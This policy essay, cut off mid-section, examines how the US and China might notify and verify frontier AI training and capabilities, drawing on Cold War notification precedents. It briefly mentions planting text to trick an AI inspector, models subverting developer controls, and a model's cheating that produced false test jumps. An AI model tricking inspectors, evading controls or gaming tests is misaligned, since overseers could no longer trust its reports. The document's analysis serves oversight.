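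A single group could still train a model alone, but at the speeds used above it would manage only about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days. A bigger weakness is that engineers keep finding ways to train with less communication. If they compressed the updates a hundredfold, the 23 days would shrink to less than six hours. The limit also does less to stop post-training, because much of that work may consist of generating attempts at problems, which looks a lot like answering customers. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training but concede that agreements may later have to cover post-training too.

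Other proposals involve inspecting the computation without revealing its secrets. Engineers could attach a secure processor to each chip to compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work and report only whether they matched. Or an AI system that both sides trust could read the laboratory's records and answer one agreed question, and its memory would then be wiped.

| Method | What the rival learns | How an operator might defeat it | How ready it is |
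|---|---|---|---|
| Power meters | Power use over time | Disguise training as customer service, or tamper with the meters | The hardware is simple, but nobody has shown that it works against disguise |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | How the chips are connected | Train with less communication | It probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment, plus inspectors on site |
| Secure processors | Whether the work matches the declaration | Break into the processor or forge its reports | Estimates for chip-level mechanisms run from two years to never |
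| AI inspectors | The answer to one question | Plant text that tricks the inspector | Early research |

Progress on verification technology has been slow. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. Two years later, IFP found that none of the main technologies was mature and that, even by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world were working on them. Governments could immediately send inspectors to count chips and install cameras that show whether any leave the building. Scher and Thiergart stress that such access can often replace missing technology. But inspections are also the kind of check most likely to reveal other secrets.

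### The project nobody declares

None of these methods can show that a country has no other project, because each applies only to computers that the inspectors know about. Ruling out a hidden project could take controls like those that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. To enforce the ban, the coalition would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information.

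A state that sends voluntary notices takes on no such duties, so the receiver has to rely on its own intelligence-gathering. Scher and Thiergart think the receiver should track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a developer can spread one training run over many small sites. But even a good count could miss enough chips for the run in the example. If an intelligence service estimates that a rival has a million advanced chips and could be wrong by 10%, the error could be 100,000 chips, which is enough for that run.

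People may be a better source of evidence than chips. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and protected whistleblowers to help verify many kinds of claim, and a large secret project would employ many people who could talk. These methods would probably work less well in a country that punishes leaks severely, so a rival could learn more from the silence of American engineers than from that of Chinese engineers.

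### "The model scored this on that test"

A laboratory can in principle prove a test result without handing over the model. Some recent chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner cannot read, a feature called confidential computing. Both sides would first read and approve a program that gives the test and marks the answers. The laboratory would then load its encrypted weights, and the rival would load its questions. The chip would release only the score, a digital signature, and a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model.

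The rival also benefits from keeping its questions secret, because they may show which attacks it fears and because the laboratory can't train the model on questions it hasn't seen. If the laboratory later releases the model, anyone with access to the weights could check that they match the fingerprint.

However, a government might be able to break into the sealed area. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks confidential computing is unlikely to be secure against everything a state could do, and it wants several countries to examine the hardware and software for backdoors. If the test ran on an American chip, China might suspect that American engineers could read the test questions or forge the score. The United States would have similar doubts about a Chinese chip.

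The signature proves only that this model got this score. The laboratory could still have a better model, or train this one further the next day. The score is also only a lower bound on what the model can do, because better elicitation might have raised it. Senders most need this method for reassuring notices, but those will usually rest on low scores, for which its evidence is weakest.

A low score would be more convincing if the rival's own engineers had tried to raise it, since they would be motivated to try hard. But they would need to read the model's failed attempts to improve their prompts, and the more of its answers they read, the more they could use to train a copy. IFP reports that Chinese companies already train their models on the outputs of American ones. Releasing only the scores would protect the laboratory's model but make the test less thorough.

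### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators with wide access could see some of what a sealed test misses. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who could watch models being trained and speak to staff. It also acknowledges that there were no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it.

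In October Anthropic gave such access to METR. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material.

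Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish some information relevant to safety, including details of its computation and training, so it shows the information to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. The same reasoning would apply to a notice. METR could in principle confirm that a training run stayed below a stated size without revealing its actual size. It might also discover a stronger model that the company had not mentioned.

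OpenAI's programme, which it announced in November with four organisations, looks narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards existed and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

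In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes another restriction, which is that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. A foreign intelligence service might learn more from such a complaint than from a favourable report.

Beijing probably wouldn't believe METR if it confirmed a notice from Anthropic on anything that mattered to Chinese security. Anthropic chose METR, and METR works in the United States, where the government might be able to order it to keep quiet. Evaluators at one company also can't rule out a secret government project elsewhere. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but those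 examiners are credible partly because the bank doesn't choose them.

Embedded evaluators could still make a false notice riskier to send. A company that lied would have to deceive six experienced people in its own offices, or persuade them to risk their reputations for it. Beijing might give some weight to their confirmation that a run was commercial, particularly if its own intelligence supported it. Washington would have less reason to trust evaluators chosen by a Chinese company if they were less free to publish than those at an American one.

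### What would joint testing need?

The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that the rivals build and guard together. Each side could bring its own test questions, and mixed teams could watch the tests. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on the test harness, the number of attempts and how to treat cheating, any of which can greatly change the result. To check for backdoors, they could buy more chips than they needed, take apart a random sample and use the rest.

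Neutral staff would be hard to find. An international network of government AI testing bodies has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not China. IFP recommends that the network cooperate with China on verification, and that the United States use its new dialogue with China to discuss which technologies each would accept and whether third parties should do the audits. IFP also admits that foreign governments may trust technology less if the US government helped develop it.

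Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. RAND estimates, according to IFP, that a small, highly secure data centre for running models would cost $37 million to $50 million as a proof of concept. But IFP warns that some verification devices give attackers and disloyal staff another way in, so a data centre cannot maximise both verifiability and security. Neither government is likely to send its best unreleased model there at first. They could start with models that anyone can already download, so that they can argue about the procedure without risking a secret.

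## What happened when states notified each other of missiles, exercises and biological research?

Rival governments have exchanged notices about armies, missiles and laboratories for half a century, mostly with simpler checks than researchers propose for AI. Some of these exchanges have outlasted related treaties, but others failed as soon as a government had something to hide.

### Military exercises in Europe

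An army gathering for an exercise looks much like an army gathering to invade. The Soviet Union and its allies held exercises in and around Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1968 and invaded that August. The 35 states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), from both sides of the Cold War, agreed in the Helsinki *Final Act* (1975) to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead.

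A notice gave the exercise's name, general purpose, area and expected dates, the states taking part, and the type and number of troops. Notification was voluntary and not subject to inspection, though states could invite observers. The Soviet Union's commitment covered only exercises within 250 kilometres of its European borders.

Later in 1975 NATO (1975) complained that the Eastern countries had not announced any major manoeuvres. By March 1978 the Warsaw Pact (the Soviet Union's alliance) had almost caught up. It had announced six manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops, compared with seven by NATO and one by the non-aligned countries, according to Hansard (1978), the record of the British Parliament.

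In a secret cable that became public in 2014, the US State Department blamed the delay on a quarrel inside the Soviet government. Soviet diplomats had apparently cut the military out of the negotiations at the last minute, and the military stalled for six months until it reached a compromise with the foreign ministry. The department also thought the two exercises Moscow had announced so far might have involved well under 25,000 troops, in which case Moscow may have announced them to improve its record.

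The Americans did not find the notices especially reassuring. Unredacted (2014), the blog of the National Security Archive, a Washington research group, describes another paper in which the State Department almost regretted the Soviet Union's "vigorous approach" to notification, because NATO was not matching it. The department suspected that Moscow wanted a bargaining chip for the next CSCE meeting. Eastern states still rarely invited observers. According to Hansard (1984), the Warsaw Pact had last invited NATO observers to a major manoeuvre in 1979.

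The same states agreed on much stricter rules in the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986). They lowered the threshold, doubled the notice period and extended the rules to the whole European part of the Soviet Union. Each state also agreed to send the others a calendar of its exercises for the coming year. A state could hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops only if the calendar listed it, and had to forecast any exercise of more than 75,000 two years ahead. Assembling a very large force without warning would therefore break the rules, whatever the force's purpose.

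A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection. The other state had to reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year. According to the US State Department's introduction to the *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (1986), a substantial agreement came within reach only late that summer, when the Soviet Union signalled that it would accept on-site inspections.

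The CSCE states built on these rules in the Vienna Document, which they adopted in 1990 and later revised several times. The 1999 version comes from the OSCE, which grew out of the CSCE. All the thresholds in the table are for land exercises.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna Document, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States announce exercises of | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured vehicles or 250 heavy guns |
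| Notice period | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Observers | If the host chooses | From 17,000 troops | From 13,000 troops, or similar numbers of weapons |
| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each country | Up to three a year in each country |
| Status | Voluntary | Politically binding | Politically binding |

A politically binding rule exposes a state that breaks it to blame, but not to a court.

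Russia later exploited the rules, which count troops as part of the same exercise only if they are under a single command. A state that divides 36,000 troops into three exercises of 12,000, each under its own command, has to announce all three but doesn't have to invite observers. If it divides them into five exercises of 7,200, it doesn't have to announce any. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their joint exercise Zapad, 300 below the threshold for inviting observers. Western governments believed the true figure was several times higher.

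The exemption for surprise exercises is harder to remove because it has a legitimate use. Commanders can't test how fast their troops react if they have to warn them six weeks ahead. A state may therefore announce such an exercise when it begins, and it has to invite observers only if the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. On 26 February 2014, Russia ordered a surprise readiness check of about 150,000 troops. The next day, armed men seized the parliament building in Crimea, which Russia annexed in March. AI developers would have a good case for a similar exemption, since they can't give advance notice of surprising test results.

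The Vienna Document also lets a state ask another to explain a worrying military action. Many states did so in April 2021 and again that December, as Russian forces gathered near Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023). Russia gave no explanation that satisfied them, which was itself a warning, and it invaded in February 2022. By then many countries had stopped hosting inspections, supposedly because of the pandemic. But better inspections would hardly have calmed anyone, because satellite photographs already showed the troops and the threat was real.

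Russia and NATO countries had known for years that the rules needed updating. Russia proposed changes before 2014, but NATO countries showed no interest. When NATO countries became willing later in the decade, Russia refused.

### Missile launches

A missile test leaves other governments only minutes to work out whether it is an attack. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) warns that the risk of a mistake is growing because more countries and now private operators are launching missiles and space rockets.

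Until 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union were required to give only partial warning of missile launches. They had to tell each other about launches that would leave their own territory in the other's direction, and they warned ships and aircraft to avoid certain areas without having to mention that the hazard was a missile. The US State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) requires each side to notify the other of every long-range missile launch, from land or from a submarine, at least 24 hours ahead. The agreement is legally binding and has no end date, though either side can leave with twelve months' notice.

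A launch notice contains little more than the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile's payload will come down. For a launch from a submarine, the sender may name only a sea or a quarter of an ocean, so the notice doesn't reveal exactly where the submarine is. The sender doesn't have to say why it is testing the missile or how well the missile works.

A state that receives notice of a missile launch can check it with early-warning satellites and radars, which detect the launch and let the state compare the missile's path with the notice within minutes. They would also detect an unannounced launch. The receiver therefore does not have to trust the sender's account of its intentions.

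The exchange has continued despite very bad relations. In 2023, as the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals broke down, the United States stopped giving Russia data on the status and location of its missiles, but both governments said they would keep sending launch notices, China Daily reported. They were still observing the agreement in August 2026, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*. The benefit of the notices is harder to measure, because any false alarms they prevented would have left no record.

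The 2002 Hague Code of Conduct extends the practice to 145 states. They promise to send each other a yearly declaration about their missiles and a notice before each missile or space launch, through an online platform that Austria manages. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium describes the Code as politically binding. The United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) considers the Code particularly relevant now because no treaty limits the spread or use of missiles.

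The Code is much looser than the 1988 agreement. It sets no deadline for notices and does not firmly define which rockets count. VCDNP's *Workshop Highlights the Evolving Role of HCoC for Global Security* (2026) notes that it also leaves out cruise missiles and drones. China, Pakistan and North Korea do not subscribe to it. On 11 August 2026 a large group of mostly European governments called on all relevant countries to join some arrangement for launch notices. They complained that recent missile tests in the Pacific had not followed the usual practice, according to the text published by the Asia-Pacific Defence Reporter.

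China accepts launch notices in some cases. It has had a notification agreement with Russia since 2009, and in September 2024 the Pentagon said that Beijing had given it some warning of a long-range missile test over the Pacific. China seems willing to announce individual launches, but not to commit to notifying all countries of every launch.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

In December 1994, Norwegian scientists gave proper notice of a rocket launch, but the notice failed. The rocket was meant to study the northern lights, in a joint project with American colleagues. On 21 December the scientists asked their foreign ministry to inform neighbouring countries, as they did before every launch. The notice gave a period, from 15 January to 10 February, instead of a date. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Norwegians had launched 607 scientific rockets since 1962, but this one, a Black Brant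 XII, was much bigger than the others. It was roughly the size of the Trident II, a nuclear missile that American submarines carry.

Early on 25 January 1995, a Russian radar crew saw an unidentified missile over the Barents Sea. It was a Norwegian launch that nobody had told them about. According to PBS Frontline's *a close call*, the sighting was alarming because the Russians regarded American submarines as the greatest threat, and a Trident launched from that area could reach the Russian mainland in ten minutes. The crew then saw the object separate into several sections, as a multistage missile would.

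The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated his "nuclear briefcase", which linked him to the commanders of Russia's nuclear forces. Russian observers soon saw that the rocket was heading away from their airspace, and the forces stood down.

Accounts differ on what happened to the notice. The Nuclear Museum says it never reached Russian officials, most likely because of a bureaucratic error. EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, maintains that Russia knew about the launch but that nobody told the radar technicians. Russian officials may also have registered the letter and filed it as one more small research rocket, without noticing that this one was larger. These failures would need different remedies. Norway could have asked for confirmation that the letter had arrived, Russia could have given its radar crews a direct line to the foreign ministry, and the notice could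 have begun with the rocket's size.

People still argue about how dangerous the alert was. A former CIA official called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) questions this, because several sources, including a former Russian diplomat, indicate that officials in Moscow quickly realised their mistake. EUCOM notes that reports differ widely on whether Yeltsin came close to authorising an attack.

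The calmer account seems more convincing. The briefcase was meant for unexplained launches, and activating it was far from ordering an attack. Relations between Russia and the United States were also fairly good, so a surprise attack was hard to believe. In a crisis, Yeltsin would already have thought an attack more likely, and the same radar signal could have pushed him much closer to a response.

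### Biological research

Biological research is the closest precedent for AI, because its peaceful and military forms can also look alike. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange declarations instead, and they expanded them in 1991.

Each April, a state submits a declaration covering the previous year, rather than reporting particular events as they happen. It lists its most secure laboratories, its research on defence against biological weapons, its vaccine factories and any unusual outbreaks of disease, and describes any past weapons programme. The commitment is politically binding, but nobody routinely checks the declarations.

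In most years since 1987, fewer than half of the members submitted a declaration, and the share rose above half only recently. Shearer, Potter and colleagues also found, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, that there were doubts about whether the declarations were complete and accurate, that they received little analysis, and that access to many of them was restricted. Members have discussed several times how to raise participation, but they last changed the forms in 2011, according to a United Nations transcript.

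Many of the states that send nothing are probably just short of staff, so a state's silence reveals little.

The Soviet Union submitted declarations from the first round in 1987 but left out its biological weapons programme, the largest any country has ever run. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation that also produced vaccines and medicines, which gave its laboratories and fermentation tanks an innocent explanation. Many of its employees knew only the part of the programme they worked on.

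An accident nearly exposed the programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited several sites in 1991, but the staff had had time to clean the equipment and prepare explanations. Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

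A data centre could hide an AI project in much the same way. If a company trained a commercial model there and then a military one on the same chips, a declaration listing the building, the chips and the commercial model would be accurate but misleading, because it would leave out the military model.

States also leave out work they consider legitimate. In 2001 American journalists revealed that US agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from ordinary commercial equipment, to see whether terrorists could do it, and had made a copy of a Soviet germ bomb for testing. The US government considered this work defensive but left it out of its declarations. A foreign government that discovered it would have had reason to suspect something worse. A government with a classified AI project would be similarly tempted to leave it out of its notices, even if the project was purely defensive.

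### The telephone link between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in 2008 to connect their defence ministries by telephone. The agreement does not require either side to call in any particular situation, give a set amount of notice, share specific information or answer the other's calls.

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China responded with large military exercises around the island and broke off several dialogues with the United States, including those between the two militaries, according to NPR's *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call* (2023). China ended these talks when the risk of a clash was unusually high. In November the two presidents agreed to resume a range of dialogues, but the defence talks had not restarted by February 2023.

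That month an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours, according to Fortune (2023), the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over the link, but Wei declined to speak to him. China's defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, sees a fundamental difference in how Washington and Beijing think about crisis communication (RSIS, 2023). Washington regards a call as a way to stop a crisis from getting worse, while the ministry's explanation suggests that Beijing regards it more as a favour to grant when relations are good enough.

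RSIS's further claim that a quick call could have prevented an unnecessary crisis seems optimistic, because Austin called after the balloon was already down. A message from Beijing several days earlier would have been more useful. China maintained that the balloon was a civilian weather craft blown off course. The Americans might not have believed this, but they would have had more reason to if China had told them before they found the balloon.

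### Which conditions would AI meet?

Launch notices have the best record of these arrangements, and the telephone link and the declarations on biology have the worst. This is partly because a launch is a clear event, so officials do not have to decide whether a missile test is important enough to announce. With exercises, observers can at least count the troops.

AI meets this condition only partly. A developer can count the computation in a training run, but there is no agreed unit for a startling test result. A compute threshold would also go out of date quickly. The threshold for announcing military exercises fell from 25,000 troops to 9,000 in 24 years, a factor of 2.8. If the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a compute threshold would have to fall by a factor of about 23 in three years to keep covering equally capable models.

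Regular use also helps. When officials send and receive notices every few weeks, they learn what a normal one looks like, and a government's decision to send one has no political meaning. Austin's call was not part of such a routine, so Wei could make a political point by refusing it. AI notices could become routine fairly easily, because several companies in each country keep building new models and large training runs are frequent, but someone has to send the first notice. Routine also carries a risk, since it may have led Russian officials to overlook the notice for the one Norwegian rocket that mattered.

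AI fares worst on independent observation. Radar can reveal both false launch notices and unannounced launches, so each accurate notice adds to the sender's reputation. A rival watching a data centre from outside usually can't tell what the chips are computing, so it might be unable to confirm any of twenty honest notices from a laboratory about its training runs. In this respect AI is much closer to biology than to missiles.

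Finally, a notice has to reach the people who interpret the evidence. American and Russian launch notices go between two dedicated centres staffed around the clock. An AI notice might instead follow the Norwegian route, from a laboratory to its own government, then to a foreign ministry, and then to the intelligence analysts studying photographs of the data centre. Nobody has tested such a route for AI. Governments could do so by sending each other practice notices and asking whether the analysts had received them, without solving any of the technical problems of verification.

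## What should a notice contain, and what should trigger it?

AI development has no single moment as clear as a missile launch. A laboratory may experiment for months, train a model in stages, test it, let its own staff use it, and release it to some customers before others. Rivals that wanted to exchange notices would have to decide which of these steps should trigger one and which facts a sender could safely disclose.

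### Five possible triggers

The table estimates how many notices each trigger would produce in a hypothetical country where ten companies each train three advanced models a year, for a total of 30. The estimates also rely on other invented assumptions.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Notices a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a training run above a compute threshold | Large projects, before the model exists | Better methods, and small military models | 30 |
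| Evaluation result near a danger level | Abilities that could harm the rival | Abilities that testers did not look for or failed to bring out | 12 |
| Unexplained jump in ability | Surprises outside the usual list of dangers | Steady progress to a dangerous level | 30, mostly false alarms |
| Wide internal deployment | Models that a company uses but does not sell | Use by a small, secret team | Up to 30 |
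| Change in who may use a model | Transfer to an army or intelligence agency | Theft, and transfers that the sender conceals | 150 |

Only the compute threshold works before the model exists. It is also easy to apply, because companies have to plan their chip use in advance. But compute is a poor guide to ability, so this trigger would catch a huge, ordinary commercial model and miss a smaller one with a better training method. A company might also divide its training into stages that each stay below the threshold, much as Russia divided its military exercises. California's law on advanced AI deals with this by counting later fine-tuning towards a model's total compute.

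An evaluation result is closer to what a rival fears. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds that governments in competing blocs keep naming the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that their operators cannot control. Testing 30 models for all four would produce 120 results, and if one in ten came near a danger level, companies would send 12 notices. But a duty to report bad results gives companies a reason not to look for them. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, raise this problem about reports to the British government and suggest that officials could promise to limit how they use the information. The same promise from a rival would reassure companies much less.

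The number of unexplained jumps depends on how surprising a score must be to count as one. Suppose a company gives each model 20 tests, predicts a range for each score, and expects 5% of scores to exceed that range by chance. Testing thirty models a year would then produce 30 × 20 × 0.05 = 30 false alarms. If the company had to confirm each jump with a fresh test, only one or two would remain, provided the second test did not share the faults of the first. Cheating like that of GPT-5.6 Sol could easily produce the same false jump twice. There is also a loophole, because a jump is no longer unexplained once the company discovers that a better training method caused it, and the company then has a valuable secret to protect.

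Internal deployment matters to a rival mainly because a hidden model can help build its successor. The rule would need to define "wide" deployment, and the number of employees with access is probably the wrong measure. Twenty researchers who each run a thousand copies of a model may get more done than a thousand employees who each use one copy.

Access changes would produce the most notices. If each of the 30 models became available to five groups in turn, such as staff, outside testers, selected customers, government agencies and the public, there would be 150 notices, and most would repeat what the rival could read in the press. A rule that covered only access by armed forces and intelligence agencies would produce a handful. These would interest the rival most, but a government would be least willing to send them.

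### Thresholds already in law

Companies already report some of these events, but to their own regulators and not to foreign rivals.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Status | What developers report, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 | That a model has reached or will reach the threshold, to the European Commission |
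| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 | Serious incidents and risk assessments of internal use, to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Serious incidents, to state regulators |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Planned and current training, and safety test results, to the federal government |

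The European rule comes closest to a notice about a training run. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends. At the speeds used earlier, a site with 100,000 chips would pass the European threshold in about three days and the American one in about a month.

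In California and New York, the compute threshold decides which developers the law covers, but starting a training run does not itself trigger a report. The first version of New York's law also required a training cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Lawmakers then replaced much of the text with California's. The two laws now share a compute threshold, as well as a revenue threshold for large developers, which have extra duties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. One of California's extra duties resembles the internal deployment trigger. Large developers must send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, as ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* explains.

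California generally allows 15 days for reporting an incident, whereas New York requires most reports within 72 hours. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* adds that New York's reportable incidents include a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls.

A rival would care about different things than these regulators do. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. A model that doubled the speed of AI research might never come close to causing such harm, yet it could alarm Beijing more than a model that did.

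Washington also cannot count on receiving the facts. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to design a scheme in which developers could give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, but the scheme is voluntary and the access starts long after the training run.

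The two countries have similar compute thresholds to start from. According to GCSP, a framework from China's standards committee TC260 has a special tier for advanced systems near 10^26 FLOP. GCSP also describes a proposal to use 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP as an international reference, but only for models with abilities well beyond those of earlier models. The ability condition would eliminate many routine notices, but it would also eliminate the early warning before training.

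### Which facts can a rival have?

*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) gives the most useful list of possible contents for a notice. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training, and to share sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Belfield proposes eight kinds of information they could share before a training run and discusses what each might give away. Because a rival is not a trusted body, a notice to one needs a stricter selection from this list.

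| Belfield's field | What it could give away | What a rival could have |
|---|---|---|
| Who will test the model, with what resources and time | Very little | All of it |
| How the company will watch for dangers during training | Weaknesses in its security | An outline |
| Start and end dates | Release plans and costs | The quarter of the year |
| Expected computation | Costs and likely performance | A range, such as 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP |
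| Expected capability and risk | Likely performance | Below, near or above a danger level |
| Training data | Sources that competitors lack | Only whether it includes much biological sequence data |
| Site, owner, energy source and total computing power | Costs, and a target for attack | The owner |
| Physical, personnel and cyber security | Weak points | Only that an outside body has checked them |

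The two fields that are safest to share describe what the company will do about danger, not how powerful the model will be, so they would do little to calm a government that feared a bid for dominance. The fields in the middle of the table matter more to such a government, but the sender would have to round them.

Belfield notes that governments can compare the dates, computation, data and expected capability, because larger training runs tend to improve performance in fairly regular ways. If the figures don't fit together, officials can ask why. Rounding the figures makes this check less precise, but it is still useful. For example, a 90-day run using between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP needs roughly 32,000 to 320,000 chips at the speeds used earlier. If a rival's satellites had found a site with a million chips, the rival would want to know how the rest were being used.

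Location is the field where Belfield's reasoning changes most when the reader is an adversary. Belfield thinks the largest sites will be increasingly obvious anyway, and suggests giving full details only to trusted bodies if publishing them would increase the risk. But a rival considering sabotage would still benefit from knowing which of several visible sites held the important run.

Mulani and Whittlestone suggest sending increasingly complete versions of one report before training, during training, before release and after release. The versions before training and before release would each be sent at least a month ahead. The same design would suit rivals, who could compare each version with the last. The report Mulani and Whittlestone propose for Britain would include the type and number of chips and the location, but a version for a rival would have to leave these out.

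Notices should also describe safeguards carefully. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that the United States could help China advance its AI while trying to make that AI safer, and considers risk management protocols and incident reporting safer subjects than technical matters. A notice can therefore state that software interrupts a model that tries to reach the internet, but leave out how the software recognises the attempt.

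### Warning systems for people on the same side

Researchers have designed two systems for passing on news of dangerous AI capabilities, but neither was meant for adversaries.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes an early-warning system for the United States. Whoever discovers that a model can do something dangerous, usually its developer or a tester, reports it to a coordinator, preferably a government office. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to the agencies and companies that can limit the harm. Software researchers already report flaws in a similar way, telling the software's maker privately so that it can fix them before anyone announces them.

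In one invented scenario, a company finds partway through training that its model can break into power grids and other critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts the US cybersecurity agency, which confirms the result. The company then uses the model to find flaws for federal agencies to repair. A year later, an adversary builds a similar model, but its attacks have little effect.

This depends on the adversary not knowing about the capability while the defenders work. O'Brien and colleagues want to limit awareness to the people who need it, so notifying a rival early would defeat their purpose. The sender could wait until it had fixed the worst flaws, but if news leaked first, the notice would look like an excuse.

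A better compromise may be available for software that both countries use. If an American model finds a flaw in a popular web browser and the browser's maker repairs it, Chinese users become safer too, and a would-be attacker can no longer use that flaw. A notice that the developer is reporting flaws to software makers is therefore more reassuring than a bare promise of good intentions, and the rival can partly check it by watching for the repairs. The sender could still withhold some flaws.

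O'Brien and colleagues would exclude a model's design, training data, and training and fine-tuning techniques even from reports to the American coordinator, because thieves might target them. They also want penalties for missing or inaccurate reports. A government can fine a company in its own territory, but not a foreign government that leaves something out.

*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, goes further by asking the recipients of a notice to act. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop training and releasing it and notify other developers. They would pause work on similar models while the first developer investigates, and everyone would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The developer could notify the others directly, announce the result publicly, or tell a third party, such as an auditor that tests models for several companies.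 Using a third party might avoid some problems with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

Alaga and Schuett want a very high danger threshold for a pause because pausing is so disruptive, though they worry that such a high threshold could let a dangerous model through. A notice that requires no action disrupts the recipient far less, so its trigger can be lower.

Between adversaries, a request to pause would probably do more harm than good. The recipient might suspect a trick to slow it down. It would also need to know which of its own models were similar to the sender's. Alaga and Schuett suggest judging this by design, size, data and computation, but the sender can't reveal much of that information. The sender can instead report its own pause without asking the recipient to do the same. Even that is risky, because a rival that believes the notice may see a chance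 to catch up.

### The GPT-6 Astra announcements

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to announce a dangerous capability before it was sure the capability existed. It addressed the public and security researchers, not a foreign government, but it faced much the same problem as the sender of a notice.

Under OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on protected targets given only a general goal.

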